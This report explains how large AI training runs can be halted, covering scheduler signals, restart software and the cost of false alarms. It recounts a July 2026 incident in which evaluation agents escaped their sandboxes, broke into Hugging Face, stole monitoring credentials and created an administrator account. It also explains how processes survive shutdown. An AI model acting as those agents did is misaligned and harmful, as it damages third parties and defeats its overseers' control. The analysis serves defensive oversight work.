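# Emergency Shutdown of Large AI Training Runs: How Fast Accelerators Can Be Halted

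## What a training run consists of and what it means to stop one

In an emergency shutdown of an AI training run, an operator stops all the run's computing as fast as possible because continuing seems more dangerous than stopping. Training sets a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how the model responds to its input. For the largest models, this takes tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, in one building or several. An operator can interrupt the run in its software, at each server, on the network or at the power supply. These methods differ in speed, the damage they do and what they leave running.

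Politicians took up the subject in 2026, usually under the name "kill switch". In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (September 2026), Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, as saying that a factory has one big switch for all its machines, while for AI the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". A bill before the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. These are three different actions, so anyone timing a shutdown must first define what counts as one.

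### From the chip to the building

The arithmetic happens on accelerators, which are chips built for the purpose, such as GPUs and TPUs. A program launched on an accelerator is called a kernel, and one kernel might multiply two large matrices. An ordinary processor in the same server queues kernels for the accelerator to run. A training step consists of many kernels. In each step, the model processes a batch of data, and the software calculates which way to adjust each weight (the gradient) and updates the weights. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes training at Meta on a cluster of that size, where a step takes about 20 seconds.

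A typical server holds eight accelerators and two ordinary processors. It also contains a management controller, a small separate computer that can switch the server off even when the server's operating system no longer responds. Engineers reach the controller over a dedicated network, and controlling a server this way is called out-of-band control.

A network connects the servers so that thousands of machines can work on one run. Accelerators constantly combine their results through collective operations, in which every participant must take part before any can continue. Meta's cluster spans several neighbouring buildings, and a message between two buildings takes about thirty times as long as one within a rack. The engineers therefore keep the most frequent exchanges inside one building and let only the gradients cross. In the exchange software that Salpekar and colleagues describe, a kernel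 waiting for data from another accelerator repeatedly checks a flag in memory until the data arrives, so a run's chips can keep executing instructions while the run makes no progress.

The scheduler is the cluster software that starts, stops and restarts jobs on the machines; Slurm and Kubernetes are common examples. The run also saves checkpoints, copies of its state from which training can resume. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, lists the contents: the weights, the optimiser's running statistics (about twice the size of the weights), the step number, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator. The checkpoint for a 20-billion-parameter model at Argonne National Laboratory was 232 gigabytes. Saving it held up training for about 24 seconds, and loading it took about a minute. Meta's run saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, or roughly every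 33 minutes at 20 seconds a step. The whole system depends on the power supply, and 100,000 accelerators at 700 watts each draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling.

Machines on this scale break often. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software for collective operations, names OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Meta among the companies racing to build single training clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators. Even if each link between a server and its switch lasted five years on average, the first failure in such a cluster would come within half an hour. Salpekar and colleagues put the interval between failures of any kind at 18 minutes. Engineers have therefore written software that detects a failure, works around it and continues the run without human approval. This saves a great deal of money, but it also makes it harder for a person to stop the run.

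### What a reinforcement-learning run adds

In the first and longest phase of training, a model learns from stored text, and there is little need to connect to anything outside the cluster. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model attempts tasks, receives scores and changes in response. Each attempt is called a rollout. *DORA* (2026) divides each training step into generating rollouts, scoring them and updating the weights. In the older, synchronous arrangement, the update waits for the slowest rollout. Developers now often let rollouts and updates overlap. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that keeps the trainer and the rollout engine on separate groups of GPUs and generates rollouts continuously.

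The model may use tools during a rollout. In *Sandman* (2026), which reports on 122 production runs, the model works on software bugs in a sandbox, an enclosed environment where it runs commands and edits files over many turns. A second sandbox then tests the result, and the trainer releases both sandboxes. Such a run uses three groups of machines: accelerators that update the weights, accelerators that produce rollouts, and servers that host the sandboxes. Some sandboxes connect to computers elsewhere. A command that stops the trainer does not automatically stop the rest.

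### The halted state

A run is halted when no accelerator computes for it, nothing restarts it, and none of its processes acts on other systems. Four fairly ordinary situations show why all three conditions are necessary.

An operator can pause a process and leave its weights in memory. The weights do nothing by themselves, so the accelerators stop computing for the run once the queued kernels finish. Whether the run is halted depends on what can end the pause. Some pauses are routine and end on their own. In *MintAct* (2026), a system for training agents that operate computer screens, the software periodically stops handing out rollouts, lets the requests in progress finish, copies the new weights across and resumes. An observer who checked during this pause would see an idle cluster and wrongly conclude that the run had been halted. A pause counts as the halted state only if lifting it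 takes a new human decision, and even then a single command can restart the run.

Killing the process is firmer but may not last, because recovery software treats a killed job as a crashed one and may restart it. Foreman reports that when a job hung on Argonne's Aurora machine in May 2026, monitoring software killed it at 21:36:41 and a new attempt started at 21:36:45, with nobody attending. The run was never in the halted state during that four-second gap.

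It is harder to judge whether a run has stopped when it loses only one of its two sites. In a fully synchronous run, the surviving site cannot complete its next collective operation, so training stops, though the chips may keep polling for a while and the scheduler may try to rebuild the job from what remains. Meta's newer design instead divides the run into 10 to 20 replicas, each a group of thousands of GPUs with its own full copy of the model. Each replica sits inside one building, but different replicas can occupy different buildings. When one drops out, the others detect the loss after a 60-second timeout, establish which replicas remain and continue training. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the interruption from 10 minutes to about 3. Salpekar and colleagues designed the system for the loss of a single replica, and losing half of them at once would be more disruptive. Still, an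 operator who cuts the power to one building should expect training to continue in the other, with lower throughput but otherwise unharmed.

In the last situation, the trainer has died but its agents are still running. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes rollout workers that run continuously, independent of the learner, and add finished episodes to a queue that outlives any one process. Nothing in that design would notify the workers if the learner died, so they would keep sampling from the latest version of the model they had. *ProRL Agent* (2026) goes further and runs rollouts as a service separate from the trainer, with software that refills the job queue as soon as it empties. Killing the trainer can even make matters worse where the trainer releases the sandboxes, as in *Sandman*, because they then stay open unless the sandbox service has its own time limit. Most people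 would say training has stopped once the weights stop changing, but the agents, which are the part of the run that can do harm today, are still running.

If an agent has started a process on somebody else's computer, the operator's own switches are no longer enough to stop it. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write that shutting down AI systems confined to data centres is relatively straightforward, but they doubt it is feasible once a system has spread widely across personal computers. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation similarly told Hall that a local cut-off is "technically trivial" and a global one almost impossible, though he thought local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

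### Acts that resemble stopping

Pausing keeps everything in place so the run can resume quickly. Slowing, which the congressional bill calls "throttle", reduces the rate of computation without ending it. A run at a tenth of its normal speed still updates its weights, and an agent that needs only one command to do damage will still send that command later.

Withdrawing a deployed model restricts people's access to a finished product. Lawfare discusses an order, since reversed, in which the Trump administration made the AI company Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Such an order can take full effect while every training run in the company continues. Barnett and colleagues therefore treat the powers to restrict training, inference (running a trained model) and post-training (further training after the main phase) as separate capacities.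 The division is useful for law, but the categories overlap in practice because rollouts are inference done during a training run.

Deleting the weights is a separate, irreversible step. Stopping a run leaves its checkpoints on disk, where investigators can examine them and the developer, or a thief, can resume training from them. Deleting the stored checkpoints of a live run doesn't stop it, because the accelerators hold the current weights in memory and the run would save a new checkpoint within half an hour.

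### Where to cut, and how gently

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts ways of cutting off an AI system by "intervention level", from the hardware and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications through which AI systems act. Each level has one or more owners, the people with technical control over the switch, who need not work for the developer. In a training run, the developer may control the job while a cloud company controls the servers and a third firm the electricity. Every level allows both narrow and broad actions. For example, an operator can block one network address or sever many connections, and can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. Broad actions do more collateral damage, and Feldgoise and colleagues think they are more likely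 to be justified when an agent has escaped its enclosure without the operator's knowledge than when a customer misuses a commercial model.

How abruptly to stop a run is a separate choice. In machine safety, the standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019) describes them for the German Social Accident Insurance, and Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* shows all three in use on a robot arm. The standard does not cover training runs, so the right-hand column below applies the categories by analogy.

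| Stop category | On a machine | On a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once; the motor coasts to rest | Cut the electricity to the servers without warning |
| 1 | Controlled stop under power, then power goes off | Finish the step, save a checkpoint, end the processes, switch off |
| 2 | Controlled stop; power stays on | Pause the run, with servers on and weights in memory |

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only stop categories 0 and 1, according to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*. By that rule, pausing a run while its servers stay powered would not count as an emergency stop, which agrees with the doubts about pausing raised above.

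In the most common form of a Category 1 stop, pressing the button starts a timer, and power goes off when it expires. Werner and colleagues warn that nothing monitors the machine in between, so the braking can fail unnoticed, and in the worst case the motor accelerates until the timer runs out. For a sugar centrifuge with a drum weighing tons, they consider it essential to monitor the deceleration itself, so that power goes off the moment braking fails. A data-centre rule such as "save your work, power off in ten minutes" has the same weakness, because everyone assumes the run is winding down during those ten minutes. It is safer to monitor the run and cut the power early if it is not winding down.

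The machine analogy fails for a process that an agent left running on another organisation's server, because cutting the cluster's electricity does not stop it. The examples in Werner and colleagues assume that a machine without power is safe, and the cases where it is not are treated separately, such as a raised load that falls when the motor loses power. Accelerators without power are safe in this sense, but the process on the other server is more like the raised load.

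A gentle stop has only a small advantage. Based on the figures for Meta's run, a category 0 stop loses at most the 33 minutes of work since the last checkpoint, while a category 1 stop might need a minute or so to finish the step and save. Losing half an hour of work is expensive at this scale, but a run that suffers a failure every 18 minutes has to handle interruptions anyway.

### The stages of a response

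Response time runs from the first sign of trouble to the halted state. Somebody has to notice the sign and decide to act, the command has to reach every machine, and the machines have to carry it out. Shutdown time covers only the sending and the execution, so:

response time = noticing + deciding + shutdown time

The final stage is confirmation, which comes after the run has halted and so strictly adds nothing to the total shutdown time. Until the halt is confirmed, though, the operator has to act as though the run were still going, and if the check fails, the time spent checking counts toward the total.

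Automatic monitoring works very well for breakdowns. Meta's diagnostic tool gathers data from all GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds and analyses it in under 5 seconds. In tests with about 1,500 deliberate faults, it identified the faulty server 97.8% of the time. But the tool is built to detect jobs that hang or slow down. When the symptom was wrong numbers, Salpekar and colleagues took from several hours to multiple days to find the cause. A run whose agents have begun to misbehave still makes normal progress, so this kind of tool would not flag it.

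Feldgoise and colleagues list what the person giving the order to stop has to know: where the incident originates, the least disruptive measure that will end it, who owns that measure and how to contact them, and how to verify the result. A company can settle much of this beforehand. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that firms without the right policies "have no prayer" with a kill switch.

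Confirming that a run has stopped gets less attention than the other stages. GPUAlert (2026), a paper about a tool that notifies people when a training job ends, illustrates the consequences in ordinary operations with the example of a job that crashes and goes unreported for four hours. The tool monitors a single process from outside, so it sees only a fraction of the activity in jobs spread over many servers, where an emergency stop would matter most.

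### How fast is fast enough

The answer depends on the hazard. Suppose the worry is the model itself, that it is acquiring abilities nobody should yet create. Take 100,000 accelerators, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, with 40% of that capacity in productive use:

10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second, or about 1.4 × 10^23 an hour

A run of 5 × 10^26 operations would last about 3,500 hours, or 145 days. An hour's delay in stopping it would add about 0.03% to the run, and a minute's delay would add 0.0005%. The weights would barely change in that hour, so cutting the shutdown time from ten minutes to ten seconds would gain almost nothing. The percentage measures computation, an imperfect proxy for ability, and it depends on the length of the run. A reinforcement-learning phase of 10^25 operations on the same machines would take about 70 hours, so an hour would be 1.4%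 of it, though a few minutes would still matter very little.

Delay matters a great deal if someone is copying the weights out of the building. The 232-gigabyte checkpoint from Argonne would pass through a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about three minutes. The speed of the link determines how much time there is to respond, and cutting the link helps more than stopping the computation.

If the run's agents are acting on outside systems, seconds may matter. If 1,000 rollouts each issue a command every ten seconds, they would issue 360,000 commands in the hour that added 0.03% to the weights, and a single command may be enough to delete a database or install a program on a stranger's machine. Stopping the trainer is less urgent. An operator who immediately cuts the sandboxes' outside connections and then ends the rollouts can usually let the trainer finish its step and save a checkpoint,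 provided that the agents have not got into the cluster's own control software. If they may have, the operator needs a way to stop the run that does not rely on that software.

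## How long people take to notice a problem and decide to stop

In the best-documented case so far, noticing the problem and deciding to stop took five and a half hours from the alert that led to the stop, and 22 days from an earlier alert that could have led to one. OpenAI was running an evaluation (a test of a model's abilities), not a training run, but it ran both in the same research environment, so noticing a problem and deciding to stop are much the same for either.

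### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. Some agents left their sandboxes, looked for answers to the test on other people's computers, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a technical report with a timeline in UTC. The table combines that report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, and its last column lists what the two documents leave unclear.

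| Stage | When (UTC) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 July, 00:06: agents reach the internet. 11 July, 16:07: first command runs on a Hugging Face server | None |
| Detection by Hugging Face | In the week of 13 July, by the 16th | Day and hour |
| Detection by OpenAI | 19 July, 12:03: automatic alert | When a person first read it |
| Decision | 19 July, by 17:37 | Who decided, and when |
| Halt | 19 July, 17:37: responders begin stopping the runs | When the last run ended |
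| Attribution | 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | Hour |

Hugging Face seems to have ended the attack on its own systems. Its staff removed the intruder's foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by the blogger skybrian, quotes the company's later reconstruction, in which the last recovered action is from 13 July at 14:14. OpenAI's evaluations continued for six more days, and agents turned to OpenAI's own network.

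Attribution took about nine days from the first command on a Hugging Face server, four of them after the attack became public, because each company held only part of the evidence. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it did not know which model was behind the intrusion. OpenAI had the agents' traces on its own systems but did not know where the agents had been. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had seen OpenAI's hostname in its own investigation.

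Hugging Face's investigators first tried to use commercial language models to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators then ran an open-weight model on the company's own machines and finished in hours what Hugging Face says would usually take days. The company advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

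OpenAI's responders began ending the runs on 19 July, a day before they knew about Hugging Face, because the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network was reason enough. The first stop came 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert, and the agents kept working in the meantime. By 14:43 they had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had full control of an underlying machine, and at 16:48 one of them created an administrator account. At 17:34 an agent solved its assigned exercise, three minutes before responders began to stop the runs.

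Halting every copy of the research model took ten days from the first stop. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work involving the model's family. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the model and its derivatives, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that had been found in the meantime.

### Where the clock starts

Response time depends heavily on what counts as the first sign of trouble. In late May, during training runs, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, the monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level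 control of it. They took the service offline and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight.

Responders began stopping the runs about eight weeks after the May observation, 22 days after the June alert, 14 days after the July incident and five and a half hours after the final alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) argues that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

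The fairest starting point is probably 27 June. By then the staff had seen the behaviour, identified the run and considered stopping it. They only had to judge how serious it was, and they got that wrong. The May observation involves a different kind of failure. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July incident did not know that the agents had a message board or why it mattered, although another team at the company had seen one in use almost six weeks earlier.

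Much of this chronology relies on OpenAI's own account. In a letter to the company, the US congressman Casar (2026) complains that the independent investigators had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. That period excludes the May observation and the afternoon of 19 July. Casar had asked for the logs, which would let outsiders check the times, but OpenAI did not provide them. He also writes that evaluations continued after both early alerts, whereas OpenAI's account implies a break of about two days after the second.

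### A stopped training run and a withdrawn model

On 20 September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the network filter, and OpenAI stopped the run, the Press Trust of India reported that month. This is the closest of the three cases to an emergency shutdown as defined above, but the response time can't be calculated from the date alone. The times of the alert, the decision and the halt would be especially useful because OpenAI had announced a new procedure for this situation a month earlier.

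Office of Senator Schiff (2026) dates the Trump administration's suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to 12 June. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply, though this is unconfirmed. Even if the figure is right, it covers only the last part of the response, because the 90 minutes began after officials had noticed a problem, argued about it and decided. The order also applied to finished products, not training runs. For both reasons, the figure is not evidence of how fast a company could detect and stop a dangerous run.

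### The procedure OpenAI described

Casar and another House Democrat, Doris Matsui, wrote to OpenAI in August to ask about its safeguards. OpenAI answered on 31 August according to Casar's reply, or on 2 September according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Reuters reviewed OpenAI's letter, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems* reports its main promise, that engineers are developing "automated shutdown capabilities". OpenAI gives the working details in its 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and in the technical report.

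Small detectors called activation classifiers monitor the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computation to examine the agent's actions, its written reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring flagging such activity.

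If OpenAI's system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a mechanism to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page. The eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

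These are two separate 30-minute periods, though press accounts usually mention only the one for verification. Together they allow an hour between when the monitor first detects a possible problem and the decision to pause. That hour doesn't include the time before detection or the time the shutdown itself takes. It is still far better than five and a half hours. At the July pace of about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, the agents would have taken roughly 160 more actions in an hour.

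The change of default may matter more than the time limit. On 27 June the run continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a run is paused unless somebody proves the alarm false. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August it has also covered every use of Astra, the company's next model, that involves tools.

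OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents had been on the internet for three days by then. But OpenAI tested the monitoring on an incident it had studied in detail, and it tuned its monitor to this kind of behaviour for its reviews of past runs. The next incident may look different. Staff who are paged must also still decide whether to stop the run, and those who looked into the June alert had enough information to do so.

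### The argument for automatic triggers

An automatic trigger removes the human decision. If an alarm is severe enough, the run stops and people find out why afterwards. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Agents can do serious harm before people have finished deciding.
2. People sometimes decide wrongly even when they have the time.
3. A monitor can recognise the dangerous cases well enough to act on.
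4. Mistaken stops cost less than the harm the trigger prevents.

The July incident only partly supports the claim about speed. OpenAI estimates that the agents went from running code in one place at Hugging Face to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Staff following the new procedure would have had time to interrupt that if the alarm had come early. Speed is therefore a weak explanation of what went wrong in July, though the claim will probably become stronger as agents get faster.

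There is better evidence for human error. On 27 June an alert directed people to the right run, and they let it continue. A trigger set to fire on that alert would have stopped the run two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but it would also have fired on every other alert of that kind, most of which are presumably harmless.

The argument for automatic triggers is most open to challenge on whether monitors are good enough. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its own monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks designed for the test. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only 8 in every run. Neither an automatic trigger nor a human responder can act on an attack the monitor misses, because both rely on the monitor's alert. Missed attacks are therefore a reason to build better monitors, but they hardly affect the choice between automatic and human triggers,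 which depends instead on false alarms.

On 19 July the agents had credentials for the security monitoring tool less than three hours after it raised the alarm. A shutdown trigger or a pager controlled by software the agents can reach might not go off when it is needed.

### What a false alarm costs

According to OpenAI's August post, monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, but the post gives no false-alarm rate or cost per stop. All figures in the following example except the 20% are therefore assumptions.

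A reinforcement-learning run uses 100,000 accelerators for 100 days. Each accelerator costs $2 an hour, so the cluster costs $200,000 an hour. Every stop costs $500,000, because the cluster sits idle for two hours while staff investigate and restart it, and half an hour of work is lost. The monitor raises a highest-priority false alarm once every five days, or 20 times during the run.

With an automatic trigger, the 20 false alarms cost $10 million and take 50 hours, about 2% of the run. With human verification, suppose the staff clear 18 of the 20 within their half hour and pause the run for the other two. That costs $1 million. Removing the human decision thus costs an extra $9 million, and the question is what the money buys. An automatic trigger is worth having if

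p × [(1 − m) × D + m × L] > N × r × c

where

- p is the chance of a real incident during the run;
- m is the chance that staff wrongly dismiss a real alarm;
- D is the damage done during the half hour of verification;
- L is the damage if they dismiss the alarm and the run continues;
- N is the number of false alarms, r the share that staff would clear and c the cost of a stop.

If p is 10%, the right-hand side is 20 × 0.9 × $500,000, or $9 million. Suppose the staff never err, so that m is zero. The automatic trigger is then worthwhile only if the damage during the half hour is at least $90 million, which is a lot for 30 minutes. Now suppose the half hour does no damage, but staff dismiss one real alarm in five and each mistake costs $500 million. The left-hand side is 0.1 × 0.2 × $500 million, or $10 million, so the automatic trigger is narrowly worthwhile. On these numbers, the possibility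 of human error is a better reason for automation than human slowness.

The result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. With one false alarm a day, automatic stops would take up more than 10% of the run and cost $50 million, and a company under commercial pressure would soon raise the threshold or switch the trigger off. False alarms also make the human procedure worse. The example has 200 false alarms for every real incident, and people who have dismissed that many are likely to dismiss a real alarm too.

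At one false alarm every five days, the objection that false stops waste too much computing looks weaker. If rollouts take up half of the run's computing, monitoring at 20% of that half uses the equivalent of a tenth of the run, about five times as much as the false stops. OpenAI has already accepted that monitoring overhead, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it tightened security.

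The example omits the harm to customers, who lose a service when a deployed model is stopped. Schiff's office warns that if American models seem liable to sudden interruption, companies and governments may adopt Chinese ones as a hedge. It notes that a Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension, though the rise may have had other causes. An unannounced pause in a training run doesn't interrupt anyone's service, so a developer can use a more sensitive trigger for a training run than for a product.

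The cost per stop also depends on how much the trigger shuts down. If it only cuts the outside connections of the group of sandboxes that raised the alarm, a false alarm might cost $5,000 instead of $500,000. The 18 unnecessary stops would then cost $90,000, and with p at 10% and no human error, the trigger would cover its cost if the half hour would otherwise do at least $900,000 of damage. Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, already lets an operator choose whether to halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. The Next Web reports that OpenAI is also working towards tiered responses. A sensible division would make the narrow cut automatic and let people decide whether to stop the whole run, with the run stopping by itself if nobody answers within the half hour.

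## Stopping the job through its software

The usual first step in stopping a run is to cancel the job through the scheduler, which is quick on healthy machines. *TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) provides a rare measurement from one of the largest cloud providers, where production jobs on 8,192 GPUs took 31 seconds on average to stop and clean up. However, the figure comes from a breakdown of automatic restarts, and the same jobs were training again about six minutes later. Making sure that nothing restarts a job is harder than ending its processes.

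### From the command to the free accelerator

To stop a Slurm job running on 16,000 accelerators, or 2,000 servers with eight accelerators each, the operator types one command, `scancel`, with the job's number. According to the command's manual page from SchedMD, the company that maintains Slurm, only the job's owner, the system's root user and people with certain administrative roles can use it on that job. Anyone else gets an error message, so a company that wants its security staff to be able to stop a run has to give them permission beforehand.

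Slurm's central controller relays the order to a small program on each server. By default it contacts 16 servers, each of those contacts 16 more, and so on. Three hops can reach 16 + 256 + 4,096 = 4,368 servers, which is enough for a job on 2,000. The 12,500 servers of a 100,000-accelerator cluster would need a fourth hop. SchedMD sets the default limit for a message and its reply at 10 seconds, and on a healthy network the exchange should take far less. The manual page warns that too many requests at once can slow the controller until it stops responding, which could happen if several alarmed people ran cancellation scripts in a loop.

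On each server Slurm then sends the job's processes three signals:

1. A "continue" signal wakes any process that somebody has paused.
2. A termination request (SIGTERM) asks the process to end. The process can catch this signal and use the time to save its work, and it can also ignore it.
3. After a grace period, 30 seconds by default, a kill signal (SIGKILL) ends whatever is left. A process cannot catch or ignore this one.

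When a process ends, the operating system closes the process's connection to the accelerator's driver, the software that controls the chip. The driver discards the kernels still waiting in the queue and frees the process's memory on the chip, so the copy of the weights held there is lost. A kernel already running may have to finish first, depending on the chip.

Kubernetes follows the same pattern with pods, which are groups of one or more containers (isolated environments for processes). *Pod Lifecycle*, from the documentation for version 1.35, also gives a default grace period of 30 seconds. A container can run a clean-up script during that time, and if the script is still running at the end, Kubernetes allows it 2 more seconds. If the program that manages containers on the server restarts during the wait, the full grace period begins again.

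Thirty seconds is harmless for a process that multiplies matrices, but in that time the 1,000 rollouts of tool-using agents in the earlier example would issue 3,000 commands before the kill signal. Code that an agent has left in its sandbox can also catch the termination request, giving it advance warning of the shutdown. Because of the "continue" signal, if an operator freezes suspicious processes and later cancels the job, those processes will resume for up to 30 seconds.

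Both schedulers let the operator skip the grace period, but doing so may not fully stop the job. Slurm can send the kill signal at once, but this ends only the programs running inside the job. The job itself keeps its servers, and if its launch script contains a retry loop, the loop can start the programs again. The operator therefore has to send the kill signal and then cancel the job. In Kubernetes, a forced deletion removes the pod from the cluster's records immediately, without waiting for the server to confirm that the pod has stopped.

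### Processes that survive the kill signal

A process cannot act on any signal, including the kill signal, while it waits inside certain operating-system calls. Linux calls this state "uninterruptible sleep". In the 2022 SchedMD support ticket *Job not ending with signals*, a company engineer traces most cases to network file system problems. A call into an accelerator's driver that never returns can have the same effect. Training processes read from network storage and call the driver all the time, so both problems can affect them.

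Slurm waits 60 seconds after the kill signal, or five times its message timeout if that is longer. If the process is still running, Slurm declares it unkillable and drains the server, which keeps new jobs off the server but does not affect the stuck process. An administrator can specify a program for Slurm to run at this point, such as one that resets the server, but none is set by default.

The logs match the settings closely. In the support ticket, Slurm stopped trying to kill the job on a GPU server 60 seconds after the kill signal. A log from 2021, quoted in the software change request *add UnkillableStepTimeout parameter (slurm.conf)*, shows 90 seconds between the start of a job's completion and its end on one server, which is the sum of the default grace period and the default wait. Both times measure only how long Slurm kept trying. The process may have survived for hours afterwards,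 and the run is not in the halted state until someone resets the server or cuts its power.

Kubernetes has a similar problem when a server drops off the network. According to the blog post *kubernetes evictions*, the pod's entry reads "Terminating" indefinitely unless somebody forces the deletion. That removes the entry, but the containers may well still be running on the unreachable machine. Stopping the management program on the server doesn't stop the containers either.

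Slurm must also track which processes belong to the job. Two of its tracking methods can lose a process whose parent has ended or which has moved to a different process group. SchedMD strongly recommends a third method, which uses a Linux feature called cgroups to keep every descendant of a process in one group. The choice hardly matters in pre-training, where the engineers know what they launched, but cgroups tracking is close to essential in reinforcement-learning runs, where the model launches processes too.

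### What happens when one participant disappears

In a synchronous run, every accelerator needs results from the others to finish its step. Killing one server in a 2,000-server run therefore stops weight updates within seconds, but the other 1,999 servers keep computing.

They wait in a collective operation for data that will never come. PyTorch's *Distributed communication package* (2017), the documentation of a widely used training library, last updated in June 2026, gives the default time limits for this wait. The limit is 10 minutes if the run exchanges data through NCCL, Nvidia's software for collective operations, and 30 minutes with the alternatives. PyTorch then aborts the operation and deliberately crashes the process, because later calculations might otherwise use corrupted data. PyTorch enforces its own 10-minute limit with a watchdog that monitors NCCL from outside.

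The limit for NCCL used to be 30 minutes as well. In the forum thread *How to set NCCL timeout to infinity*, a user posted the log of a process that had waited 1,804 seconds when the watchdog caught it. PyTorch's developers later shortened the default to save cluster time, noting in *Change ProcessGroupNCCL default timeout to 10 min* that collective operations should generally time out within seconds. But operators can set any limit, and Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025), which describes training on newly introduced accelerators, still reports jobs that hung on NCCL timeouts of more than 30 minutes.

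Slurm doesn't cut the wait short. By default, when one process in a job crashes, the scheduler lets the others continue.

During the wait, the accelerators look busy because the waiting kernels keep polling for data, so a utilisation reading that counts any running kernel can stay near 100%. The operating system also still lists the process as alive. Foreman's watchdog therefore checks whether the job has stopped printing output. In the May 2026 incident on Aurora, the job printed its 37th step and then nothing for 30 minutes, until the watchdog reached its limit.

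A stalled run does not meet the definition of the halted state, because its accelerators are still executing instructions and the eventual crash usually triggers a restart.

### Software that undoes a stop

Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, is the standard example of how fragile synchronous training used to be. The largest version trained for 54 days on up to 16,000 GPUs. Foreman counts 419 failures in that time, about one every three hours, while Lao and colleagues put the average interval at 2.7 hours. One failed GPU could stop the whole job, which then had to restart from the last checkpoint after the faulty machine was replaced. Even then, software handled 99% of the failures automatically.

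Newer figures show that immature hardware still fails just as often, but that recovery has become much faster. *SIGMA* reports that soon after the hardware arrived, jobs on more than 1,440 accelerators ran for a median of 2.67 hours between failures. By July 2025, jobs on 2,048 accelerators had run for more than 79 hours without interruption, and the average recovery time had fallen from 2.5 hours to under 10 minutes. The cloud provider's jobs on 8,192 GPUs took 6.47 minutes to restart: half a minute to stop, a minute and a half to find replacement machines, and nearly four and a half minutes to load the checkpoint and set up the software. Lao and colleagues reduced the interruption to around 20 seconds on 1,024 GPUs by preparing machines in advance.

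An operator who kills a run's processes without disabling recovery has only until the run restarts to notice and correct the mistake. That was plenty of time when recovery took 2.5 hours, but 20 seconds leaves practically none.

Recovery software often has several layers, and Foreman's setup at Argonne has three. The innermost relaunches a hung or crashed process within seconds. A wrapper around it replaces faulty servers within minutes. The outermost resubmits the whole job to the scheduler when it crashes or reaches its time limit, and restarting this way can take hours. In one example, the job reserves 512 servers for training and 10 as spares. The wrapper loops until the job succeeds, time runs out or no spares remain. A safeguard ends the loop after two attempts that never complete a training step, but killing a healthy run would not trigger it.

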